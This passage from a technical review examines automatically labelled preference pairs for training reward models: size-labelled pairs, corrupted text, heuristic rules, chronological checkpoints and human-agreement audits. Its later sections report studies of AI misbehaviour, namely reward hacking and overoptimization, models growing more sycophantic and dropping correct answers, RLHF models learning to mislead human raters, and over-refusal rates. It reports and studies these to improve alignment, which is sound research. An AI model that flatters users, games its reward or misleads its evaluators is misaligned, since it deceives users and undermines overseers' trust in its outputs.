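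*Olmo 3* used the same two Qwen3 models as SmolLM3, because few open models wrote out their reasoning at the time and the developers lacked a varied pool of answers for a judge to rank. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, fine-tuning on the larger Qwen3 model's answers lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The gains from DPO were mainly in mathematics, coding and logic puzzles, but the score for following instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

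The benefit also lasted through reinforcement learning, the next stage of training. Afterward, a model first trained on size-labeled pairs averaged 74.1, compared with 71.9 for one trained without them, although each figure comes from a single run. Unlike in the Tülu experiment, the teacher was much stronger than the student, averaging 83.2, so this result does not show a model surpassing its teacher.

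For the chat version of Olmo 3, the developers found that the size-labeled and judged pairs complemented each other. According to the RLHF Book's slides *from research to practice*, they widened the gap between chosen and rejected answers in the judged pairs too, by forcing weak models into the pool and rejecting the worst answer.

### Learning who wrote the answer

With a single pair of models, every difference between the two writers helps to predict the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how much. Suppose a feature, such as the use of headings, appears in a share p_c of the larger model's answers and p_r of the smaller model's. Someone who looked only at this feature and guessed when it did not separate the two answers would predict the label with an accuracy of

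1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2.

If the larger model is correct 70 percent of the time and the smaller one 50 percent, correctness predicts the label on 60 percent of pairs. If the larger model uses headings in 90 percent of its answers and the smaller one in 30 percent, headings predict the label on 80 percent. Assuming that correctness and headings are independent within each model's answers, a reward model trained on unlimited data would give a wrong answer with headings a 90 percent chance of beating a correct one without them.

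Curci and colleagues measured differences in answer length and formatting between paired models from several families. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote the longer answer in 82 percent of its pairs with the 0.6-billion-parameter version, and the larger Gemma 2 model did so in 87 percent. Answer lengths were nearly balanced in the OLMo 2 pairs, but on mathematics problems a simple classifier using only formatting features, such as bold text, could usually tell the two OLMo models apart. It separated another pair of models perfectly.

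They also replaced the judged answers in an existing dataset with answers from single pairs of models and trained OLMo 2 1B on the results. Training on the original dataset raised the model's average score by 4.8 points, while training on the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Six other models also did worse when trained on one such version than on the original.

This conflicts with the results for Tülu, and nobody has fully explained why. Curci and colleagues did not test the two Qwen 2.5 models that had worked best for Geng and colleagues, and most of the models they trained were already finished chatbots. But OLMo 2 1B, which was not a finished chatbot, also failed to improve. Developers therefore can't assume that an untested pair of models will match a judge.

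Curci and colleagues tested indirectly whether stylistic differences caused the poor results by drawing answers from nine models, ranked in three tiers by benchmark scores. With more models, no single stylistic feature predicts the label as consistently. The average gain rose from 0.6 to 1.5 points for one model and from 0.8 to 2.0 for another, but did not rise for Mistral 7B. All the gains remained well below those from judged data. They did not remove the stylistic differences and retrain, so they did not prove that style was the cause.

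The bold-heading experiment shows that DPO can exaggerate a superficial difference between the two answers. DPO's loss keeps falling as the score gap between them widens, so the loss doesn't limit the model to three headings. If the larger model's answers are typically 500 characters longer, as they were with Qwen3, DPO can likewise make the trained model's answers far longer than any in the data.

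*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* examined a difference that, unlike headings and length, was not visible in the pairs. The test used factual questions that the model could answer correctly, each followed by an objection from the user. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chatbot gave up its correct answer 12 percent of the time before DPO and 32 percent afterward. Training on the size-labeled pairs alone raised the rate to 35 percent, and reversing those labels lowered it to 0.6 percent.

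The pairs contained no examples of a model giving in to a mistaken user. Only 11 of about 260,000 involved a factual correction by the user, and both answers complied in each of those. But the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 was 22.5 times as likely to give in as the 0.6-billion-parameter version. Across 15 models trained on different pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates of giving in accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the students' rates. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs had little effect, so the signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset. Someone reading a sample of pairs would have missed it, but would have found it by testing the two teachers for sycophancy.

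### POLAR and the missing direction

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, deliberately trained a reward model to recognize whether two answers came from the same language model. In their method, POLAR, the reward model scores an answer by comparing it with a reference answer. Each training example has two answers from one language model and a third from another. The reward model is trained to score the second answer above the third when the first is the reference. This requires no human labels, and the answers come from a large and varied pool of models.

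At this stage the reward model can measure how similar two language models are, but it can't determine which is better. Dou and colleagues point out that any standard for ranking answers has an opposite that ranks them in reverse. A difference between two models is equally consistent with both standards, so ranking the models requires other information.

In POLAR, people rank three answers from the same model, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst, with the best as the reference. Because all three answers come from one model, the reward model can't succeed by recognizing which model wrote an answer. When a developer later uses the reward model for reinforcement learning, a good reference answer serves as the target.

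The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter reward model chose the preferred answer 81.0 percent of the time on science and engineering tasks and 85.5 percent on creative writing, compared with 54.8 and 57.9 percent for leading alternatives. Some of this advantage may come from the reference answer, which ordinary reward models don't use. Still, the results suggest that learning to recognize writers is useful preparation for a reward model, as long as it then learns from human labels which answers are better.

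Labeling by model size also marks one response in each pair as preferred without human effort, but the preference applies to every difference between the two models. It favors the larger model's sycophancy along with its better reasoning.

### Damaged text and reasoning

Corruption avoids some of these problems because both texts can come from the same writer. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) cut passages of mathematical web text in two and trained reward models to score the real continuation above continuations from other passages. The labels are almost always right, and each batch of 32 passages supplies 992 comparisons, because every opening has one real continuation and 31 false ones.

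Training on 11 million tokens raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench 2 by 7.7 percentage points over its untrained starting point. The gain was largest in mathematics, at 16.1 points, and accuracy on safety questions rose by 5.4 points. These are the best results at any point in training, so they are somewhat inflated. The model's overall score was still only about 36 percent, while a 7-billion-parameter model that had started as a chatbot reached 57 percent.

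The gain Fan and colleagues measured depended heavily on where they cut the text. It fell from 7.7 points to 0.8 when they cut only between sentences. Their procedure for keeping sentences whole discarded many passages, so the false continuations mostly came from unrelated documents, and the reward model could reject them by topic. When they allowed cuts within sentences, many false continuations came from the same document, so the reward model had to check whether the text followed from what came before.

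Nearly perfect labels also did not prevent overoptimization. When Fan and colleagues left out the penalty they normally used to keep scores close to zero, the reward model chose worse solutions to school mathematics problems as the number of candidates grew, and eventually did worse than random picks.

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, damaged reasoning in a more controlled way. A process reward model scores each step of an argument, so it needs examples in which the first bad step is known. They started with a chain of logical deductions that a computer had checked. They changed one step, for instance by applying a rule backward, and recomputed the later steps as if the changed one were true. For most types of error, the computer then confirmed that the new step did not follow from the earlier ones. They translated both chains into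 English with the same names and background.

Without recomputing the later steps, the damaged chain would contradict itself, and a reward model could learn to detect the contradiction instead of the bad step. Using the same names and background also removes many superficial clues, but pairs labeled by model size have neither of these safeguards.

The resulting reward models were better at choosing among eight solutions to logic problems. Average accuracy rose from 52.8 to 59.1 percent with Llama and from 56.7 to 61.5 percent with Qwen. On a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning, the Llama model's score rose from 4.1 to 19.2 out of 100, a clear improvement but still a poor score. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates cover a limited range of errors and that the method best suits problems with an explicit logical form.

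A developer can also create pairs by improving texts instead of damaging them. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) builds pairs by having an AI model revise existing answers, and reports that models learn more from preference data when the two answers contrast clearly. The labels are correct only if the revision actually improves the answer, whereas making an answer worse is usually easy.

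### Easy pairs and informative pairs

Fan and colleagues' results illustrate a general trade-off. When two answers differ greatly in quality, almost any labeling rule ranks them correctly, but a reward model can also rank them correctly using almost any feature. It may learn to recognize nonsense and still be unable to choose between two sensible answers, as it must during reinforcement learning.

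The Bradley-Terry loss adds to the problem because a pair's influence on training is proportional to the probability that the reward model assigns to the wrong order. Once the preferred answer scores 5 points higher, that probability is 0.7 percent, so the pair has about one seventy-fifth of the influence of a pair with equal scores. Adding thousands more of these easy pairs would teach the model very little.

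Hard pairs are more informative, but their labels are less reliable. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used summaries for which people had recorded their confidence in each preference. A 70-billion-parameter judge agreed with the human labels less often on pairs where people had been unsure. A reward model trained on AI labels also did much worse on those pairs.

The proposed solution combines three kinds of pairs. In the easiest pairs, one answer comes from a model told to respond well and the other from a model told to respond badly. Intermediate pairs replace one of these with an ordinary answer. The hardest pairs contain two ordinary answers, and only these need a judge model to rank them. The reward model trains on all three kinds in order of difficulty, and a policy then trains against the reward model. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the policy's answers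 to those of the original 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each method used the same number of pairs.

| Pairs used for the reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pairs only | 85% | 88% | 81% |
| Ordinary answers ranked by a judge | 88% | 90% | 85% |
| Easy to hard | 93% | 95% | 92% |

Easy pairs alone did slightly worse than judged pairs, even though they needed no judge and had cleaner labels. The mixture did better than either. The table does not show how much of the improvement came from the variety of pairs and how much from their order. The results suggest that a developer with automatic labels could use them for the easy and intermediate pairs and save human or judge labels for the close ones.

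A wide gap can still be useful when the two answers are long and detailed. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems. The rejected solutions always came from a 3-billion-parameter model, while the preferred ones came from models with 4 to 49 billion parameters. Using stronger models for the preferred solutions barely changed the results in mathematics but steadily improved them in science and coding. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the widest gaps in a judge's ratings of the reasoning worked at least as well as training on all 16,500.

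This conflicts less with the results on hard pairs than it may seem to. Even a reasoning model's poor solutions usually address the right problem, so the reward signal has to come from the reasoning or the writing style. Lee and colleagues found that the logical connection between steps was the most reliable basis for selecting pairs, which suggests that the signal did not come from style alone.

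They also tested whether correct final answers mattered, using pairs of solutions from a single model. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged about 71.1 percent in mathematics. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones raised this to 73.0 percent, but every other combination also helped, including preferring incorrect solutions to correct ones. A higher benchmark score after DPO is therefore weak evidence that the labels were right. Training on the same pairs with the labels reversed, as Geng and colleagues did, is a much better check.

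## How often automatic labels agree with human judgments

GPT-4o's judgments matched Geng and colleagues' model-size labels on 80.5 percent of pairs, but these are not the judgments of the people a chatbot is supposed to please. Checking labels against human judgments is hard because people often disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier choices.

### How often people agree

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that two people agree on which summary is better in 73 to 77 percent of pairs. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed on 71.4 percent of pairs on average, and all three agreed on 57.8 percent. They agreed more often about reports on law and science than about reports on the arts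 and daily life.

The same person can also judge the same comparison differently a second time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68 percent of them. The figure was 74 percent for comparisons where they had first called one answer much better and 59 percent where they had called it slightly better.

If every pair has a right answer, and two labelers with accuracies a and b make their errors independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

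agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

By this formula, two equally accurate experts who agree on 71.4 percent of pairs are each right on about 83 percent. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats 71.4 percent as a practical upper bound for models trained on these labels. The actual upper bound is higher, because a model that always picked the right answer would match a single expert on about 83 percent of pairs.

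AI judges can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. The best judge that Lee and colleagues tested agreed with human labels on 78 percent of pairs of summaries, compared with 73 to 77 percent agreement between people. However, they used only summaries on which the human labeler had been confident, which makes the judge look better in this comparison. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80 percent agreement between people on 300 pairs, and over 90 percent between AI judges. The AI judges may agree more often because they are more accurate than people, or because they share the same biases.

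Agreement also depends on which annotators are counted. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from ratings of harmfulness in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. The same automatic label could therefore start or stop matching the majority on those prompts.

### Simple rules on chatbot data

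The most detailed comparison of automatic labeling rules with human choices is the 2024 study by Hauptvogel and colleagues. They wrote rules for several datasets of chatbot answers. Crowdworkers chose the better answers in HH-RLHF, and mostly graduate students did so in MT-Bench. In a third dataset, UBP, the preferred answer was the one GPT-4 rated highest on average for qualities such as truthfulness. The table gives each rule's accuracy, with its coverage in brackets.

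| Preferred answer | HH-RLHF | MT-Bench | UBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 52% (89%) | 70% (95%) | 67% (95%) |
| Harder to read | 53% (75%) | 60% (69%) | 58% (69%) |
| Less varied vocabulary | 54% (51%) | 62% (62%) | 64% (53%) |
| More positive in tone | 52% (84%) | 59% (70%) | 56% (65%) |
| More numbers | 53% (7%) | 64% (63%) | 72% (51%) |
| More phrases typical of preferred answers | 54% (28%) | 59% (31%) | 61% (29%) |
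| Fewer harmful words | 58% (4%) | not used | not used |
| Fewer offensive words | 60% (1%) | not used | not used |
| All rules merged by a label model | 53% | 68% | 66% |

On pairs not used to fit the label model, the merged labels were right 53 percent of the time for HH-RLHF and 64 percent for UBP.

Hauptvogel and colleagues left the keyword rules out for UBP because the pattern was reversed there, with more harmful words in the answers GPT-4 had rated higher. They did not expect this reversal to hold elsewhere. The decision was sensible, but a person had to examine the rules and judge what a model would learn from them.

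They conclude that simple rules work better on AI-labeled data than on human-labeled data. MT-Bench doesn't fit this well, since people labeled it and the length rule reached 70 percent there. Its answers came from six models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. If the stronger models also wrote longer answers, length would have partly indicated which model wrote each answer.

Merging the rules added little. The length rule alone would be right on 69 percent of MT-Bench pairs and 67 percent of UBP pairs if random guesses replaced its abstentions, slightly more than the merged labels. The rules probably share many errors because longer answers repeat more words, which lowers the vocabulary measure, and have more room for numbers.

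The label model was also far too confident, as one would expect with shared errors. In one experiment on HH-RLHF, it gave 67,176 of 137,484 labels a confidence of at least 90 percent. If that confidence had been justified, about 70 percent of all the labels would have been right, but only 53 percent were. None of the rules checks facts. For a question about when Nebraska joined the union, the label model ranked the answer "What year?" above "1867".

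### What the weak labels did to reward models

The formula for how much more data random errors require shows how little a 53 percent accurate label is worth. The error rate r is 0.47, so

1 / (1 − 2r)² = 1 / 0.06² ≈ 280.

A developer would need about 280 such labels to replace one human label from the same dataset. Hauptvogel and colleagues could add 130,248 weak labels to 14,472 human ones on HH-RLHF, but even if the errors were random, the weak labels would be worth only about 470 human labels.

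The reward models were based on DeBERTa V3, a small language model, and trained on different mixtures of original and weak labels. The table gives their F1 scores, which are roughly comparable to pairwise accuracy here. "Best mixture" is the highest score with any number of weak labels, added in order of the label model's confidence, highest first.

| Dataset | Original labels | No weak labels | Best mixture | All weak labels |
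|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 14,472 | 59.5 | 57.7 | 52.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 1,448 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 51.7 |
| UBP | 5,726 | 71.6 | 73.5 | 65.6 |
| UBP | 1,146 | 65.1 | 68.3 | 64.5 |
| MT-Bench | About 900 | 71.2 | 78.2 | 76.0 |

Adding a few hundred to a few thousand high-confidence labels helped a little when original labels were scarce or the rules were fairly accurate. Adding all of them lowered the score in every row except the last.

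On HH-RLHF, random errors could explain most of the loss. The 130,248 weak labels outnumber the human labels nine to one and carry almost no signal, so weighting all labels equally dilutes the human ones. By the same algebra, the whole mixture is equivalent to about 3,400 human labels. The reward model scored 53.8 with 2,895 human labels and no weak ones, close to the 52.1 it scored with the mixture. Giving the weak labels much less weight would have avoided most of the loss.

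On UBP, adding 51,531 weak labels to 5,726 original ones lowered the score by 6 points. The weak labels were 64 percent accurate, so if their errors had been random, the mixture should have been equivalent to about 7,400 original labels and the score should have risen slightly. With all the weak labels added, the reward models scored close to the label model's accuracy, whether they had started with 1,146 original labels or 5,726. The reward models had probably learned the labeling rules. Length and vocabulary are easy for a reward model to detect, so errors that come from them don't average out.

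MT-Bench was the exception, with a gain of 7 points from about 16,500 weak labels. The researchers made these pairs by having two 7-billion-parameter models answer new prompts, so nobody knows how accurate the labels were. The test set had only 386 pairs, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points. The best of the 13 mixtures scored 78.2, but the average was 74.3. A developer who didn't use the test set to pick the best mixture could more realistically expect a gain of 3 points.

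### Relabeling pairs that one model was presumed to win

Like model-size labels, the labels in several datasets rest on the assumption that the stronger model wrote the better answer. In the Orca DPO pairs, for example, the answer from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-turbo is always labeled as preferred. In *Clean an existing preference dataset*, Argilla, a data-labeling software company, describes having GPT-4-turbo rate both answers in all 12,859 pairs. Argilla shuffled the answers first so the judge couldn't use their position as a clue.

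GPT-4-turbo rated the other answer higher in about 2,000 pairs and rated the two equally in about 4,000. The presumed order held in about 77 percent of the pairs with a winner, but in only 53 percent of all pairs. GPT-4-turbo came from the same developer as the presumed winners and may have favored their style, so human judges might have reversed more pairs.

Argilla removed the ties, corrected the reversed pairs, and kept only pairs whose preferred answer scored at least 8. It also removed prompts that overlapped with a mathematics benchmark. A model trained on the remaining 5,922 pairs did better than one trained on the full dataset. The comparison doesn't show which of these changes helped.

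The 80.5 percent agreement between GPT-4o and the model-size labels may also overstate how often people would agree with those labels. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65 percent of the time. If the two kinds of disagreement were independent, the size labels would agree with a person on about 59 percent of pairs. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different data and different versions of GPT-4. The labels' true accuracy would also be higher than 59 percent, since human annotators make mistakes.

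An automatic label can be right even when it differs from the human label. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) compared automatically computed scores with human choices on about 5,200 pairs and found 68 percent agreement. On the pairs where they disagreed, training on the automatic labels gave better benchmark results than training on the human ones. Similarly, in *RLTHF*, DPO worked better after researchers reversed the human labels that conflicted with a trained model's output.

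*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) searched for wrong labels more selectively, by looking for records that made a language model worse at predicting the labels of similar records. An AI judge then examined the suspicious ones. On HelpSteer2, a set of graded answers, the judge confirmed contradictory ratings in 18 of 70 suspicious pairs and in 4 of 70 randomly chosen pairs. Repairing or removing suspicious labels in the HH-RLHF training data raised a DPO model's accuracy on preference pairs by only 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points. Such small gains would be expected if most of the remaining errors are random.

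### Rules and a judge that disagree

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) compared rule-based and judge labels on chatbot answers, many of them to sensitive requests. For the rule-based labels, a 70-billion-parameter language model first answers fixed questions about each prompt and response, such as whether the user wants step-by-step instructions and whether the response is a refusal. Eight written rules then turn these answers into a verdict, such as "justified refusal" or "harmful compliance", and the response with the better verdict is labeled as preferred.

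The same language model also judged the responses directly. The two methods agreed on 350 of 443 pairs, or 79 percent, and gave opposite labels on the other 93. Because one model supplied both sets of labels, some of this agreement may come from shared mistakes.

The 93 reversals clearly affected training. A 12-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on the rule-based labels refused 40.5 percent of harmless prompts that merely looked unsafe, compared with 45.6 percent when trained on the judge's labels. It refused about 85 percent of toxic prompts in both cases. The rules seem better at avoiding unnecessary refusals, but the researchers chose the pairs using the rule-based method, so the result may not hold for pairs chosen another way.

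Six people checked the language model's answers about 200 prompts, but nobody checked the preference labels. On 43 of 182 prompts, the model answered that the user wanted step-by-step instructions when the people judged otherwise, and it never made the opposite error. On a sensitive topic, wrongly identifying a request for instructions can make the label favor a refusal over a helpful answer. The recorded answers are valuable here because they reveal a systematic error that an overall agreement rate of 79 percent would hide.

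### Human evidence on chronological labels

No study appears to have been designed to measure how often chronological labels on language model outputs agree with human judgments. Some have measured this incidentally by asking people to compare answers from before and after a training run.

In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with about 800 steps of reinforcement learning. The reward combined checklists written for each prompt, an overall rating and automatic checks of requirements such as length. Three people compared answers from earlier and later in training on 150 prompts, without knowing which came first. By majority vote, the later answer won 76 times, lost 13 times and tied 61 times.

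A chronological label would have matched human judgments on 85 percent of the pairs where people picked a winner (95 percent confidence interval: 77 to 91 percent). Counting each tie as half a win lowers the figure to 71 percent. By majority vote, four AI judges gave the later answer 95 wins and 20 losses, so they picked a winner more often than people did.

Lee and colleagues asked people to rank answers without allowing ties. Answers from models trained with reinforcement learning beat those from the starting model in 68 to 74 percent of comparisons for summaries and 63 to 66 percent for helpful dialogue, depending on the source of the reward. The later answers tended to be longer, but they still did better after the researchers adjusted for length. On the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, the later models showed no meaningful improvement after a correction for length, so chronological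 labels from those runs would mostly have taught a reward model to prefer longer answers.

All these comparisons use the first and last models of a run, where chronological labels should be most accurate. If quality is normally distributed and improves evenly over the run, labels that are right 71 percent of the time for the first and last models would be right about 61 percent of the time for checkpoints half a run apart, and 52 percent for checkpoints a tenth of a run apart. Nobody has checked with human raters whether accuracy falls this way.

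### An audit of chronological labels

An audit could answer this by sorting pairs into nine groups, combining three checkpoint gaps (such as a tenth of the run, a third and nearly all of it) with three length comparisons (the later answer is clearly longer, about the same length or clearly shorter). The table shows each group's margin of error at 95 percent confidence, assuming the groups are the same size and accuracy is near 50 percent.

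| Total pairs | All pairs | One gap or one length group | One combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | ±5 points | ±8.5 points | ±15 points |
| 1,200 | ±3 points | ±5 points | ±8.5 points |

Four hundred pairs are enough to show whether the labels are useful on average, but not where they fail. The larger sample is worth collecting if the developer plans to train on many thousands of labels. The overall estimate should weight each combination by how common it is in the training data, which widens its margin of error somewhat.

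Much smaller audits are common. For *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026), an AI judge agreed with 43 of 45 labels (96 percent) on pairs of shopping results. With so few pairs, the confidence interval runs from 85 to 99 percent, and the developers note that this is not human validation. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) used a better design, in which two people independently judged a stratified sample. Its dataset deliberately included both close and clear comparisons.

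Three people should judge each pair, in random order and without knowing the checkpoints, with ties allowed. Raters' mistakes make a good label look worse, and taking the majority vote reduces this effect. If each rater is right on 83 percent of pairs, a label that is 80 percent accurate will agree with one rater about 70 percent of the time and with the majority of three about 75 percent of the time. The auditor can estimate the raters' accuracy from how often they agree with each other and correct for it, as long as their errors are independent.

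Errors that raters share with the labels are harder to correct. If both favor long answers, the audit will count padding as an improvement. Broukhim and Weibel (2026) found in *Same Words, Different Judgments* that people who listened to answers showed less length bias than people who read them, so the bias depends partly on how the answers are presented. The auditor could test for this bias by adding about 50 control pairs in which one answer is a padded copy of the other. If raters often prefer the padded copy, their judgments can't show whether chronological labels share the bias, and the auditor would need raters who check the content more carefully.

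Accuracy can vary between training runs, so the pairs should come from at least ten runs, with each prompt and answer used only once. The auditor should also report results for each run, because one collapsed run can go unnoticed in an average.

If a combination has 133 pairs and the later answer wins fewer than 55 of them, counting each tie as half a win, the auditor can be fairly confident that the labels there are wrong more often than right. The developer should then drop those pairs or have people label them.

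## Training runs in which later outputs are worse

When a run makes a model worse, chronological labels mark the worse output as better. In language models, the best-measured cause is overoptimization, training so hard on an imperfect reward that the true reward falls while the measured one keeps rising. Other runs improve a model on average but also make its answers longer, more flattering or more persuasive, and a reward model can score those traits as quality.

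### The overoptimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the scores of a large reward model as the true reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs with it, trained other reward models on those labels, and then trained policies against them with reinforcement learning. The true reward rose at first and then fell, closely following

R(d) = d (α − β log d),

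where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the initial one, and α and β are constants fitted to the run. Without a penalty for drifting, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so it can stand in for time.

The peak is at d* = e^(α/β − 1). If x is the distance from the initial policy divided by d*, every such curve has the same shape:

true reward as a share of its peak = x (1 − log x).

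If a run has five checkpoints, at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the peak distance, their true rewards are 0, 85, 100, 89 and 61 percent of the peak. Chronological labels are wrong for four of the ten pairs, because the last checkpoint is worse than the three before it and the fourth is worse than the third. The table gives the same calculation for a run with many evenly spaced checkpoints.

| Run ends at | Final true reward, as a share of the peak | Checkpoint pairs in the wrong order |
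|---|---|---|
| Peak distance | 100% | 0% |
| 1.5 times | 89% | 21% |
| 2 times | 61% | 45% |
| 2.72 times | 0% | 68% |

The final checkpoint stays better than the first until the run reaches 2.72 times the peak distance. Someone who compared only those two checkpoints could therefore approve a run in which nearly half of the pairs, or more, were in the wrong order. These figures describe average quality, and random variation in individual answers would bring label accuracy closer to 50 percent on both sides of the peak.

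The formula also fits DPO and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the true reward and found the same rise and fall. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not prevent the decline. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the decline can begin before these methods finish their first pass through the data.

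### Recent runs that deteriorated

Measured and true reward also diverge in newer experiments. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to satisfy checklists, using a judge model to decide which items each answer met. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger one graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score peaked near step 200 and had fallen by 21.5 points at step 600. If that fall was steady, the later checkpoint scored lower with the stronger judge in at least 210 of the 435 pairs of graded checkpoints.

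The stronger judge could be biased too, but a constant bias would shift its whole curve up or down without causing a decline. Yang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a bias that changed with the model's style could cause one.

Other runs had objective measures of quality. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that received separate rewards for searching, for citations that looked well grounded and for correct formatting. Its share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent while its training reward rose.

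The clearest failure is in *Better Call Reward* (2026), which tested a legal reasoning model on 320 questions before and after reinforcement learning. Only one of the two versions was right on 145 of the questions, and in 141 of those cases it was the earlier version. Chronological labels, which prefer the later answer, would have been right on less than 3 percent of these 145 questions. After training, the answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

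Signs of reward hacking also became 26 percent more common over a small training run at Google, according to a passage from the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

### Length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three kinds of preference data, then compared the rewards of answers whose lengths fell within the same 20-token range. In a second experiment, they replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. AI judges compared the resulting answers with the starting model's.

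| Data | Average length in tokens | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions | 100 to 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 203 to 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Dialogue | 59 to 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Chronological labels would agree with these judges more often than not. But on the web questions, the later answer would usually be more than twice as long as the earlier one, so a reward model could fit the labels well by scoring answers on length alone.

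The judges may themselves favor long answers, but length alone does not explain their choices. On web questions, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48 percent of the time. Training on the length reward produced shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens, that won more often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model ruled out repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to write more.

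A developer could try to balance the pairs so that the longer answer wins no more often than the shorter one. When Singhal and colleagues did this with human-labeled web questions, their reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, so it had learned little besides length. On dialogue, its scores still correlated with length at 0.62 after balancing. Chronological pairs would be even harder to balance after a run like the one on web questions, because output lengths before and after training barely overlapped.

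### Flattery

Sycophancy does not increase as steadily as output length. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly documented models after each training stage. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 was sycophantic.

| Test | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
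| Agrees with the user's opinion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Flatters the user in personal advice | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

In all three models, supervised fine-tuning made the model more likely to agree with users' opinions and flatter them in personal advice, but less likely to abandon a correct answer. Labeling outputs from after this stage as better than earlier ones would therefore favor the more flattering model on questions of opinion and the firmer one on questions of fact. Preference training, which many researchers blame for sycophancy, increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

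Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 lines of open models through 741 checkpoints. They gave each model a moral question and an answer presented as its own, then measured how much more often it changed that answer after the user disagreed than after the user made a neutral remark. For OLMo 3, the difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps, when instruction data entered the training mix. Later training raised it in one version of the model and lowered it in another. Across the lines of models, the difference typically changed by 11 points, up or down, between the pretrained model and the released one.

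A newer release can also be worse than the one it replaces. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts.

### Persuasion without correctness

If later answers are more convincing but no more correct, human raters may confirm the wrong labels. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, with questions about long stories and with programming problems. People had three minutes to judge each story answer and ten to judge each program, without knowing whether it came from before or after reinforcement learning. Training raised the share of outputs they accepted as correct by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the stories, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs.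 Correctness barely improved, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a 1.8-point drop in correctness for the story experiment with the 9.4-point rise. In that experiment, among questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 46.7 percent of the earlier answers and 70.2 percent of the later ones.

These results are weaker evidence than they appear. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models did not see the stories, so they could reward an answer only for sounding right. With full stories, a newer model and a few other changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. Chronological labels from the repaired run would mostly favor the better answer.

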